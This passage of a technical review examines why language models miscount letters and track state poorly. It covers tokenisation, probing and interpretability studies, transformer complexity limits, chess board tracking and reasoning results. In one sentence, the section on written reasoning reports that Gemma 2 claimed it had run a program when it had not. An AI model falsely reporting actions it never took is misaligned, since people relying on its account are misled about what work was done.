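Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which requires the whole output to be correct. A network that handles each of 16 words correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 1% of sentences right. At 90% per word it gets 19%, and at 99% it gets 85%. Steady progress on single words would therefore look like a jump in the score. Cosma and colleagues reply that earlier work found the same turning points with more gradual measures. Scoring also can't explain why the rise comes later with a larger vocabulary.

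Cosma and colleagues draw on *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which applies a theory of how networks of links become connected. The tokens can be pictured in one column and the letters in another, with a line from a token to a letter once the network has learned that the token contains it. The first lines form small, separate clusters. As more lines appear, the clusters suddenly join up, and on this account the network then begins to generalise. Cosma and colleagues take the threshold to be proportional to √(|*V*| · *k*), where |*V*| is the number of tokens and *k* the number of letters in each. When they divided training time by this quantity, the learning curves for different vocabularies nearly coincided.

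Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the skill by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Their results for networks of different sizes allow a check. The table gives the number of training steps before the letter skills appeared, for tokens of four letters:

| Main network | Vocabulary | Tokens only | With letter module |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million parameters | 8,192 | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
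| 10 million parameters | 16,384 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With tokens only, the delay was a factor of 1.44 for the middle network and 1.36 for the largest, close to the prediction. These results support the square-root rule, but other kinds of learning could follow the same rule without clusters joining up.

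The last column shows results with the researchers' remedy, an added one-layer transformer with about a million parameters that receives the letters of each token. The main network's layers can use this module's output, but the network still takes in and produces ordinary tokens. With the module, the smallest network learned the letter tasks about as quickly as one 15 times its size did without it. Cosma and colleagues say that the module stops vocabulary size from affecting when the skill appears, but in two of the three networks it still appeared later with the larger vocabulary.

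They also trained on sentences from Wikipedia with the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The small network never learned the letter tasks from tokens alone, but the version with the module did. Large models may still be able to learn spelling from tokens, since the larger networks in the table learned it sooner. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and its only mistake was "beckend" for "backend". In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) taught models more about spelling by varying how the tokeniser split the same text during training, which showed the models that different tokens can make up the same word.

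### Single letters in the prompt

GPT-4 spells almost perfectly, yet its successor GPT-4o miscounted the r's in about 15% of the words that Conde and colleagues tested. This is a problem for the idea that models miscount because they don't know the letters. One way to find out what goes wrong is to keep the model the same and change only how the question is presented.

*Broken Tokens?* gave three small models one token per letter. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in letter counting rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, which left about four fifths of its errors. On *CUTE* (2024), the English character test used for Bolmo, all three models did worse with single letters. Llama fell from 68.0 to 52.7, Qwen 2.5 from 70.0 to 61.2, and OLMo 2 from 55.3 to 49.6.

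These drops probably reflect the unfamiliar format more than any harm from seeing letters. When given single letters, OLMo 2 kept an average of 62% of its usual performance across 20 varied tests, but 90% on *CUTE*, where visible letters may have offset some of the damage. Llama and Qwen show no such advantage, since they lost slightly more on *CUTE* than on average. Versions of these models not trained to follow instructions treated the split text as misspelled and continued in the same style, with sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear".

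A clearer result comes from *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, which had GPT-4o mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. Without separators, the tokeniser merges neighbouring letters. With spaces or commas, each letter has a token to itself, but the token often includes the separator as well. Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas between them, gives every letter a token of its own. The researchers tested 1,000 strings in each condition, with and without written reasoning:

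| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No separator | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model reasoned in writing, the change of format raised its accuracy on the shorter strings from 45.7% to 96.8%. Its weights did not change, so it already had a working method for counting but lacked usable information about the letters it had to count. The quotation marks may also have helped by making the string look like a list, but such a large gain is hard to explain unless hidden letters were a serious obstacle.

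When GPT-4o mini answered directly, the format made almost no difference on the longer strings. If a's and b's are equally common, always answering 17 for a 35-letter string would be right about 13% of the time, which is better than the model did in any format. It still could not count the letters when they were visible, so something other than hidden letters must have caused these errors. Since written reasoning raised accuracy from 7.9% to 56.1% on the same input, the most likely cause is that counting takes more steps than the model can complete before it answers. Even with reasoning, it got 44% of the longer strings wrong. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

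"Strawberry" has only ten letters, but models sometimes get the number of Rs wrong even after writing out every letter. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model spelled the word correctly as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, said it saw one R, and then answered two. The paper suggests that the word's tokens contributed to the error, but the model had already spelled the word out, as in the "seventeen" video. The answer also contradicted what the model had just said, so it probably didn't come from counting.

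A memorised answer or a habit of giving small numbers could produce this kind of error. Even a model that has memorised the right answer, "three", will miscount if the word is misspelled with an extra r, whether it receives tokens or letters. In one variation on the question, Rabe and colleagues got a wrong count from Gemini by adding an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in parentheses.

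## What a network represents about the letters in a word

GPT-4's nearly perfect spelling shows that a model can learn which letters its tokens contain, even though the number it receives for each token doesn't encode them. The network first turns that number into a vector called an embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The embedding might already contain the spelling, or later layers might have to add it.

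Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied how four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters represent spelling, using only tokens of at least five letters (*Spelling-out is not Straightforward*). Given three worked examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without a mistake, while Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.9%. They then trained a separate probe for each of the first five letter positions to predict the letter from the token's embedding alone. In three of the models, the probe got the first letter right over 80% of the time, but accuracy fell at each later position. In Amber, even the first letter was hard to predict from the embedding.

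Hiraoka and Inui also trained probes on the layers above the embedding, just before the model writes each letter. If the model is spelling "token" and has written "t o", the probe uses the activations at "o" to predict the "k". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped, and then rose sharply at a point they call the "breakthrough", a little under halfway through Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, this was also the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled. The middle layers therefore seem to retrieve each letter when the model is about to write it.

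The near-perfect accuracy in the last layers is less informative, because the activations there determine the letter that the model is about to write. Later layers can still recover the spelling despite the weak result for embeddings, because every token has its own embedding, which they can use to look up letters that the embedding itself doesn't show. A probe tested on tokens it wasn't trained on can't do this, since it has to rely on patterns that many tokens share. The experiment does show that a model can spell a word correctly without having all its letters available at once. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models learn spelling as a skill in itself, and that it need not carry over to tasks such as reversing a word.

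### Which letters, without their order

An earlier study found much more information about letters in the embeddings, but on an easier task. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to detect whether a token contains a given letter anywhere. On GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the probes had an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100, compared with 48.4 with random vectors in place of the embeddings. Letters late in a token were only slightly harder to detect than early ones. Knowing which letters a token contains is closer to what counting requires, though a model also has to know that "berry" contains two r's.

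A probe can also beat chance without any information about spelling. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that can recognise adverbs will often be right about the letter y. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only a tagger's estimate of each token's part of speech and whether it was a name, the probes scored 61.2, where guessing gives about 50. Probes on GloVe, an older set of word vectors computed from which words occur together, scored 67.6. These regularities can't explain a score of 93.7, but they could inflate any spelling probe's score.

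Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models learn spelling partly because the same word can appear as different tokens. GPT-J's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" as one token after a space but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary". It splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Information about a word's letters would help a model connect these forms. In a small test of the idea, the researchers trained simple word vectors on text in which they had split 5% of the words at random. The probe score rose from 63.2 to 66.0.

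### Changing a word's first letter

Neither study tested whether a model uses the letters that a probe finds in its embeddings. MW and JB tested this for first letters in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then added a multiple of a probe's vector to a token's embedding. When they added the vector for M to "body", GPT-J gave M as the word's first letter but still defined the word as "the physical structure of a living organism". In 300 trials with random tokens and letters, the model gave the new first letter 94% of the time, and 98% after they made all the vectors the same length.

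Removing information about the first letter was harder. After the embedding's component along the correct letter's vector was subtracted, GPT-J still named that letter for about 94.5% of tokens. It must therefore have another way to find the first letter, although the first experiment shows that it also uses these vectors.

GPT-J also had trouble when asked in a single step whether a word contains a certain letter. It did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes to everything. It answered yes when asked whether "peace" contains a g, but didn't include a g when it spelled the word out. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes could read which letters a token contains from the same model's embeddings, so the information was there in some form. GPT-J is a small, old model with no training in following instructions, and it may not have learned to answer this sort of question.

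### Twelve models that could not count

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) looks for the same kind of gap in letter counting. It tests twelve open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including six further trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave the models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer.

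The true count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%. The models did not do much better. This balance makes them look worse than they would on ordinary words, where a habit of answering "1" is often right. The versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%. With 10,000 prompts, luck would rarely shift a score by more than one percentage point, so their answers must have reflected some information about the count.

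The researchers then trained linear probes to read the count from the activations. They did this separately for each letter and layer, at three places in the prompt. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over letters:

| Where the probe reads | What it has to recover | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Each token of the word | the count in that token | over 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | the count in the whole word | over 80% |
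| Last token of the prompt | the count in the whole word | under 80% |

Most of the information about the count reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, though some seems to be lost along the way. Probes could also read the correct count when the model went on to give a wrong answer.

### Looking for the point where the answer goes wrong

To find out what happens to the count after that, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It takes the network's last step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer, the researchers measured

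Δₚ = *P*(the model's eventual answer) − *P*(the correct answer).

They ran this on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. The gap widened mainly in the last layers. They report that the final layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen's default is "1", while Llama's is effectively a random guess.

Besides its attention heads, each layer has an MLP block, which processes each token's vector on its own. The researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the gap, in percentage points:

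| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | 4 | about 0 |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Qwen's two figures for the last layer add up to 17 points rather than 30, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The other method was activation patching, which is a form of intervention. The researchers run the network on two prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" (one) and the number of p's (two). They copy the activations at one place from the first run into the second and check how far the preference for "one" returns. If Δ is the score of the first prompt's correct answer minus the average score of its two strongest rivals, the share restored is

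(Δ after patching − Δ in the second run) / (Δ in the first run − Δ in the second run).

A value of 1 means the copied activations restore the preference completely, and a negative value means they weaken it further. No single attention head carried the count to the end of the prompt. Effects of under 5% were scattered over many layers. One head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which the researchers take as further evidence of suppression. They place this head in the final layer, but they label that layer 32, and the model has 36 layers.

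### Whether anything was suppressed

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* concludes that models often compute the correct count, but that their last layers then suppress it. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks.

Δₚ can grow without any suppression of the correct answer. In an early layer, the network may not yet be predicting a number, so that "1" and "2" both have a probability of 1% and the gap is zero. Suppose that "1" ends up at 50% and the correct answer, "2", at 20%. The gap has grown by 30 points, but the correct answer has become 20 times as probable. The gap must also end up positive on every prompt in the sample, because the sample includes only prompts that the model got wrong. If the network were overruling a correct count, that count would be the most probable number in some layer and then lose its lead. The averages don't show how often that happened.

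A network that doesn't compute a clear count may also default to a common answer. If the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B push the output towards "1" for every word, they cause errors when the count is two or three and help when it is one. The researchers call these layers a "negative circuit", but that term fits only the cases where the layers cause errors.

The probes raise a separate difficulty. The researchers did not use control tasks of the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed, and argue that they didn't need any because no word in the test set appeared in training. They add that a probe can't infer a letter count without access to the characters. Separate words do prevent the probe from memorising answers word by word, but the results with parts of speech and GloVe vectors contradict the second argument, since those probes detected letters better than chance without any characters. Other clues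 could help as well:

- Words with three e's are usually longer than words with one, so a probe could use any trace of word length.
- Different words can share tokens. A probe that has learned to associate the ending "ness" with two s's can apply this to new words.
- Kaushal and Mahowald kept different forms of a word together when they divided their data. In this study, only exact words had to be separate, so "distribution" could be in the training set and "distributions" in the test set.

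The accuracy is probably too high for such clues to explain all of it. For a common letter, the probe's data contained equal numbers of words with zero, one, two and three occurrences. A probe that could tell only whether the letter was present would score 50%, well below 80%. But for a rare letter such as q, there may have been enough words only for zero and one occurrences, in which case the probe would only need to detect the letter. The reported averages combine both kinds of letter. A comparison with an untrained network, as in the Othello and chess studies, would show how much of the score to discount.

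Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show that the model had worked out an answer. Each probe dealt with one letter, so it may have detected a fact about the word's spelling that is present whichever letter the prompt asks about. To answer, the model has to pick out the right letter, add up its occurrences and turn the result into a number. A stronger test would train a probe to recognise "two" for some letters and check whether it works for others.

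### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, makes a similar claim about a task in which tokenisation doesn't hide the items being counted. The model has to count how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces, with each "apple" a single token. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly.

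Changing the separator between words can correct a model's count. Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly with commas, line breaks or vertical bars. It also counted correctly with spaces when the question was reworded. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 even with commas, but it correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1. The effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B is unclear because the paper's main results show commas correcting its answer, but a later passage reports that no separator did. The corrections are good evidence that the format of the list can cause a wrong count. Commas don't do any of the counting for the model, so the change meets Millière and Rathkopf's test for a genuine obstacle to performance.

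The evidence from inside the models is less convincing. Linear probes recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99 in nearly every layer of Llama 3.2 1B), but Venkatesh trained them on only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words. Each extra word also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could recover the count from a network that represented only its position in the text. The probes also did well on lists of different words, as they would if they were detecting prompt length. Length might also explain some of the models' correct answers, since Qwen2.5-3B still answered that there were ten apples when one of the ten words was "banana".

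Venkatesh traces the errors to an MLP block late in each network that replaces the count with a fixed wrong answer. The paper's measurements for Llama 3.2 1B are evidence against this. Just before the block, the logit lens gives 12 as the leading number for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so at ten apples the block replaces one wrong number with another. Llama 3.2 3B fits the claim better. With ten apples, the leading number is 10 before the block and 14 after it. But the leading number before the block is also 10 for lists of 11 and 12.

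Disabling the blocks points the same way. In the smaller model, Venkatesh set the block's output to zero. In the larger one, the most effective change was to replace it with its average output on lists of different words:

| Apples in the list | Llama 3.2 1B, normal | Llama 3.2 1B, block off | Llama 3.2 3B, block averaged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
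| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

With their blocks turned off, the smaller model never gives the right count, while the larger model's answers follow the length of the list and are never off by more than one. The larger model's result is the best evidence in either counting study that a network can contain a roughly correct count that a later part overrides, but it comes from one model and six lists.

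### Counting characters to the end of a line

A study of a different kind of counting gives an example of stronger evidence. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width, as in old emails and source code. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line contains so far, though its input tokens come with no lengths attached. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

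In their main example, the lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more with its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 79%. The researchers found that the network

1. adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break;
2. works out the width of the earlier lines in a similar way;
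3. compares the two to estimate how much room is left;
4. compares that with the length of the word it expects next.

A linear probe can read the number of characters in the current line from the network's activations after its second layer (layer 1), with an *R*² of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisted curve, nearly all of it within six dimensions. For the comparison in step 3, certain attention heads in effect rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

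Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the network uses this count. When they erased the six dimensions, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, its prediction of a line break changed to match. They could therefore read the count and edit it with the expected effect on the output, as a causal state representation requires.

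They also used what they had learned to cause errors. The characters "@@" have a special role in files that record changes to software, and some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted Haiku's prediction of the line break, whereas most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Haiku does have a record of the line's length, but the misleading cue had distorted it. Someone who saw only the misplaced line break could wrongly conclude that Haiku has no such record.

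This success doesn't carry over to counting the r's in "strawberry". To break lines, Haiku needs only the length of each token, not its letters, and an approximate total is often good enough. The first heads involved multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Probes for the exact count were typically off by about five characters. The result still fits Cosma and colleagues' explanation of poor spelling, since line breaks give a model constant practice at counting characters but ordinary text gives it almost none at counting letters.

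T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same count in open models, using lines of up to 150 characters. It was usually harder to read than in Haiku and appeared in later layers:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best *R*² for position in the line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.363 (GPT-2) |

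Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more parameters, so T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they did not show that these models use the count. Gemma 2 9B was also one of the twelve models that scored near chance at counting letters. A failure at one kind of counting is therefore poor evidence about another, even within the same model.

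### How often the right count is there

The letter-counting study allows a rough estimate of how often a probe can recover the correct count when the model answers wrong. Suppose that a probe recovers the correct count on 80% of prompts and the model answers 33% correctly. Even if the probe is right every time the model is, the probe is also right on another 47% of prompts, where the model is wrong. Since the model is wrong on 67% of prompts, the probe would recover the correct count in at least 70% of the model's errors. The true figure could be lower, because the probes and the models were not tested on the same mix of words, and because probes do worse at the place where the model produces its answer.

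This estimate covers only counts that a probe can read. Models could work out the right count and then give a different one much less often than that, but the actual rate is unknown. None of these studies edited a letter's count inside a network to see whether the answer changed, as MW and JB did with first letters and Gurnee and colleagues did with line lengths. The twelve models are also small by 2026 standards, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not hold for much larger ones.

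## What one forward pass can compute and what written reasoning adds

GPT-4o mini counted the same letters far more accurately when it reasoned in writing, which suggests that some tasks take more steps than one forward pass allows. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes this idea precise and extends it to chess played from a record of moves.

### Shuffling five pieces

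A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, but its layers run one after another. A network with 32 layers gets 32 rounds of computation per pass, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. This limit hardly matters for some problems. If a text lists every flick of a light switch, the number of flicks determines whether the light ends up on, and a network can add them up in any order. But if a text describes someone swapping five cups, the result depends on the order of the swaps.

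Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that tracking a chess position can be as hard as tracking the cups. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, while White passes the time by moving a piece between a1 and b1. These 12 single moves in UCI notation exchange whatever stands on a8 and c8:

`a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1`

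Rooks and queens both move in straight lines, so the record looks the same whichever of them is moving. To determine whether the rook is back on a8 after many such swaps, a network has to track the whole sequence of moves. PGN would name the piece each time, as in "Ra7" or "Qa7", and the researchers note that this may make tracking easier.

The limit on transformers follows in three steps:

1. Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems keep the same depth however long the input gets.
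2. Shuffling five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows.
3. Chess in UCI notation includes the shuffle, so it is at least as hard.

If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track every chess game exactly, however long the game. The difference is widely conjectured but had not been proved when the paper appeared. The proof also assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, which is a generous assumption because real networks have fixed precision.

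The theorem concerns an idealised chess without the rules for draws. Under the current rules, a game ends after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That leaves room for about 12 exchanges in a row, and no real game can go on forever. The theorem also doesn't give a length at which any particular network must fail.

### Why 40 moves are within reach

A network can save steps by combining moves before it has computed the position. In UCI, g1f3 means that whatever stood on g1 is now on f3, and g1 is empty. For a run of ordinary moves, a list of 64 entries can record, for each square, where its occupant came from. To join two runs, the network looks up each entry of the later list in the earlier one. It can do this for all neighbouring pairs of moves at once, then for pairs of pairs, and so on. Castling, promotion and en passant captures need extra handling.

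Each round doubles the number of moves covered, so seven rounds are enough for 128. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can use this kind of doubling to track any system with a fixed, finite set of states. For an input of *n* tokens, their construction needs

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A game of 40 moves by each side has 80 single moves. If each is one token, 33 layers are enough. With 80 layers, as in the largest version of Llama 3.1 that they discuss, the construction handles more than 200,000 tokens. (The paper's introduction gives 440,000, about twice what its own formula for the maximum length allows.) General-purpose models usually need several tokens per move, but doubling the length of the input costs only four more layers.

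The formula covers the number of layers but not their width, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what transformers learn in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on shuffles of five objects. Using the best of several training runs, the number of layers *d* needed for 95% accuracy after *n* shuffles closely followed *d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8. By this equation, 80 shuffles take about 15 layers. Making the layers wider helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width let the model track only about seven more shuffles.

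Ordinary chess should be easier than these shuffles. A 40-move game has 80 single moves spread over up to 32 pieces, so the average piece moves only two or three times, and a network can trace most pieces back to their starting squares in a few steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes how a shallow network can use such shortcuts to fit a process that seems to require reading the input step by step. Limited depth is therefore a poor explanation for a large model's illegal move in an ordinary game, especially after only four moves.

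We also can't reliably predict what a network will learn from what it can represent. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers for longer inputs even on an easier kind of shuffle that lies within TC⁰. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks that look almost identical. One is to recognise strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other uses "ab" and "aabb". Transformers can extend one task to longer strings much better than the other, and theories of what transformers can represent don't explain why.

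### Counting by averaging

Counting is difficult for a different reason. Attention heads compute weighted averages, which don't preserve totals. The lists "a a b" and "a a b a a b" have identical averages, so a network also needs information about length or position. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways to count how often an item occurs in a list.

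In the histogram method, each kind of item has its own direction in the network's vectors. A single layer can count the items of each kind perfectly in a list of any length if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds. If there are more kinds than dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere.

The other method needs fewer dimensions. The network attends only to copies of the item it is counting, so each of *c* copies gets 1/*c* of the attention, and an MLP block has to convert that share back into *c*. The shares for two and three copies, 0.5 and 0.333, are easy to tell apart, but those for 99 and 100 copies are 0.0101 and 0.0100. To distinguish such close values, the MLP block needs a number of neurons proportional to the length of the list.

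"Strawberry" is far below either limit, since the alphabet has 26 letters, the word has ten, and the vectors in a large model contain thousands of numbers. These theorems are more relevant to long lists with many different items.

Training also affects how well a model counts in one forward pass. Yehudai and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to count items and answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which the researchers describe as trained heavily on code, mathematics or artificial logic data, did far better, though they also got worse on longer lists. The researchers attribute this decline to the architecture, but tests of such small models on lists unlike their training data can't show where the limit lies for larger models.

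### Networks trained to write out the board

Walker and Lyons ran the most direct test of these ideas in chess. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, and compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network updates a stored state at each move, so the number of updates grows with the length of the game, whereas a transformer has to recompute the position from the record of moves.

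The table shows how often all 75 items in the position were correct. The two-layer networks have about 8 million parameters, and the six-layer networks have 35 to 43 million. The full-length random games average 328 single moves, compared with 69 for the human games.

| Design | Human games, 2 layers | Human games, 6 layers | Random games of human length, 2 layers | Random games of human length, 6 layers | Full-length random games, 6 layers |
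|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 39.1% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 74.7% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.6% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 88.4% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

With two layers, the transformer does far worse, as the theory would suggest. With six, it gets every position right in 99.6% of human games. Its accuracy is still 99.95% on positions that never occurred in the training games, so memorised positions don't explain this result. It gets every position right in 76.6% of random games of the same length, so part of its success on human games depends on their familiar patterns.

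Mamba-3 kept the state best overall. The ranking of the others depends on the length of the game, as these results for the six-layer networks in full-length random games show:

| Single moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 160–180 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
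| 240–260 | 72.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 13.2% |
| 320–340 | 37.6% | 34.5% | 46.4% | 1.3% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

After 500 single moves (250 by each side), no network got a complete position right, but on average only two to five of the 75 items were wrong, and some of those were move counters. Over all the full-length random games, Gated DeltaNet had every square right 87.4% of the time but both counters right only 65.9% of the time. Human games rarely last 250 moves, so the networks had probably seen few move numbers that high in training. The recurrent designs also broke down in long games, although they don't have to fit the whole game into a fixed number of steps, so a lack of long games in training is at least as plausible a cause as the transformer's limited depth.

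This experiment shows that a shallow transformer can compute the position in one pass for games of normal length. It doesn't show that ordinary text teaches a general-purpose model to do so, because these networks received the correct board as a training signal after every move.

### Adding steps by writing

According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of sequential steps a transformer can take is limited by its depth when it answers directly, but writing *T* intermediate tokens raises that number to *T*. In chess, a model could write out the position after every move, so it would need only the latest position and the next move to produce the new position.

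How much this helps depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove results for three amounts:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track any system with finitely many states, including the five-object shuffle.
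- If it may grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method.

These are again results about what suitable weights could do. The hobby leaderboard, chessbenchllm, shows how much reasoning helps actual models at chess. It rates several of them both ways:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Rating with reasoning | Games | Legal moves | Rating without | Games | Legal moves |
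|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 1085 | 22 | 100.0% | 220 | 54 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 1430 | 39 | 99.7% | 487 | 59 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1072 | 62 | 99.7% | 645 | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 38 | 97.2% | 103 | 20 | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 1010 | 17 | 96.2% | 175 | 30 | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (medium) | 1174 | 5 | 95.7% | 7 | 9 | 93.4% |

The comparison for GPT-5.2 is based on the most games. The reasoning version is rated 427 points higher than the non-reasoning version, so it should score about 92% against it. If errors were independent, reasoning would raise the model's chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one from 36% to 89%. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger but is based on only 14 games in total, so the true difference could be anything from about 500 to 1,850 points.

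More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at low reasoning effort, 464 at medium, 378 at high and 501 at the highest setting, and the uncertainty ranges all overlap. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which doesn't reason before it moves, is rated higher than every entry in the table.

Since the leaderboard supplies the position on every turn, these gains are not evidence that reasoning helps a model keep track of the board.

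Counting tests address that question more directly. GPT-4o mini's large gains from reasoning came when the prompt already separated the letters, so they reflect the benefit of counting in steps rather than of spelling a word out first. For ordinary words, which a model has to both spell out and count, Xu and Ma found that reasoning before answering worked more robustly and efficiently than further training or worked examples.

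Written reasoning helps only if each step is right. Yehudai and colleagues also let Gemma 2 reason step by step, and it still failed on long lists. It lost its place, inserted items that weren't in the list, or wrote that it had run a program when it hadn't.

### Notes on unfamiliar games

Leading models now keep written records of state without being told what to record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a set of new turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for keeping track of the game. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In other notes, the model lists the lengths of movable parts or plans a series of changes to them.

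In the standard version of the test, the model can carry forward only the notes it keeps, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort. In a second version, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, and the model scored 98.6% at the same effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard version and 96.7% in the second. So the notes were useful but left out much of what the model needed. In the second version, it completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who solved them.

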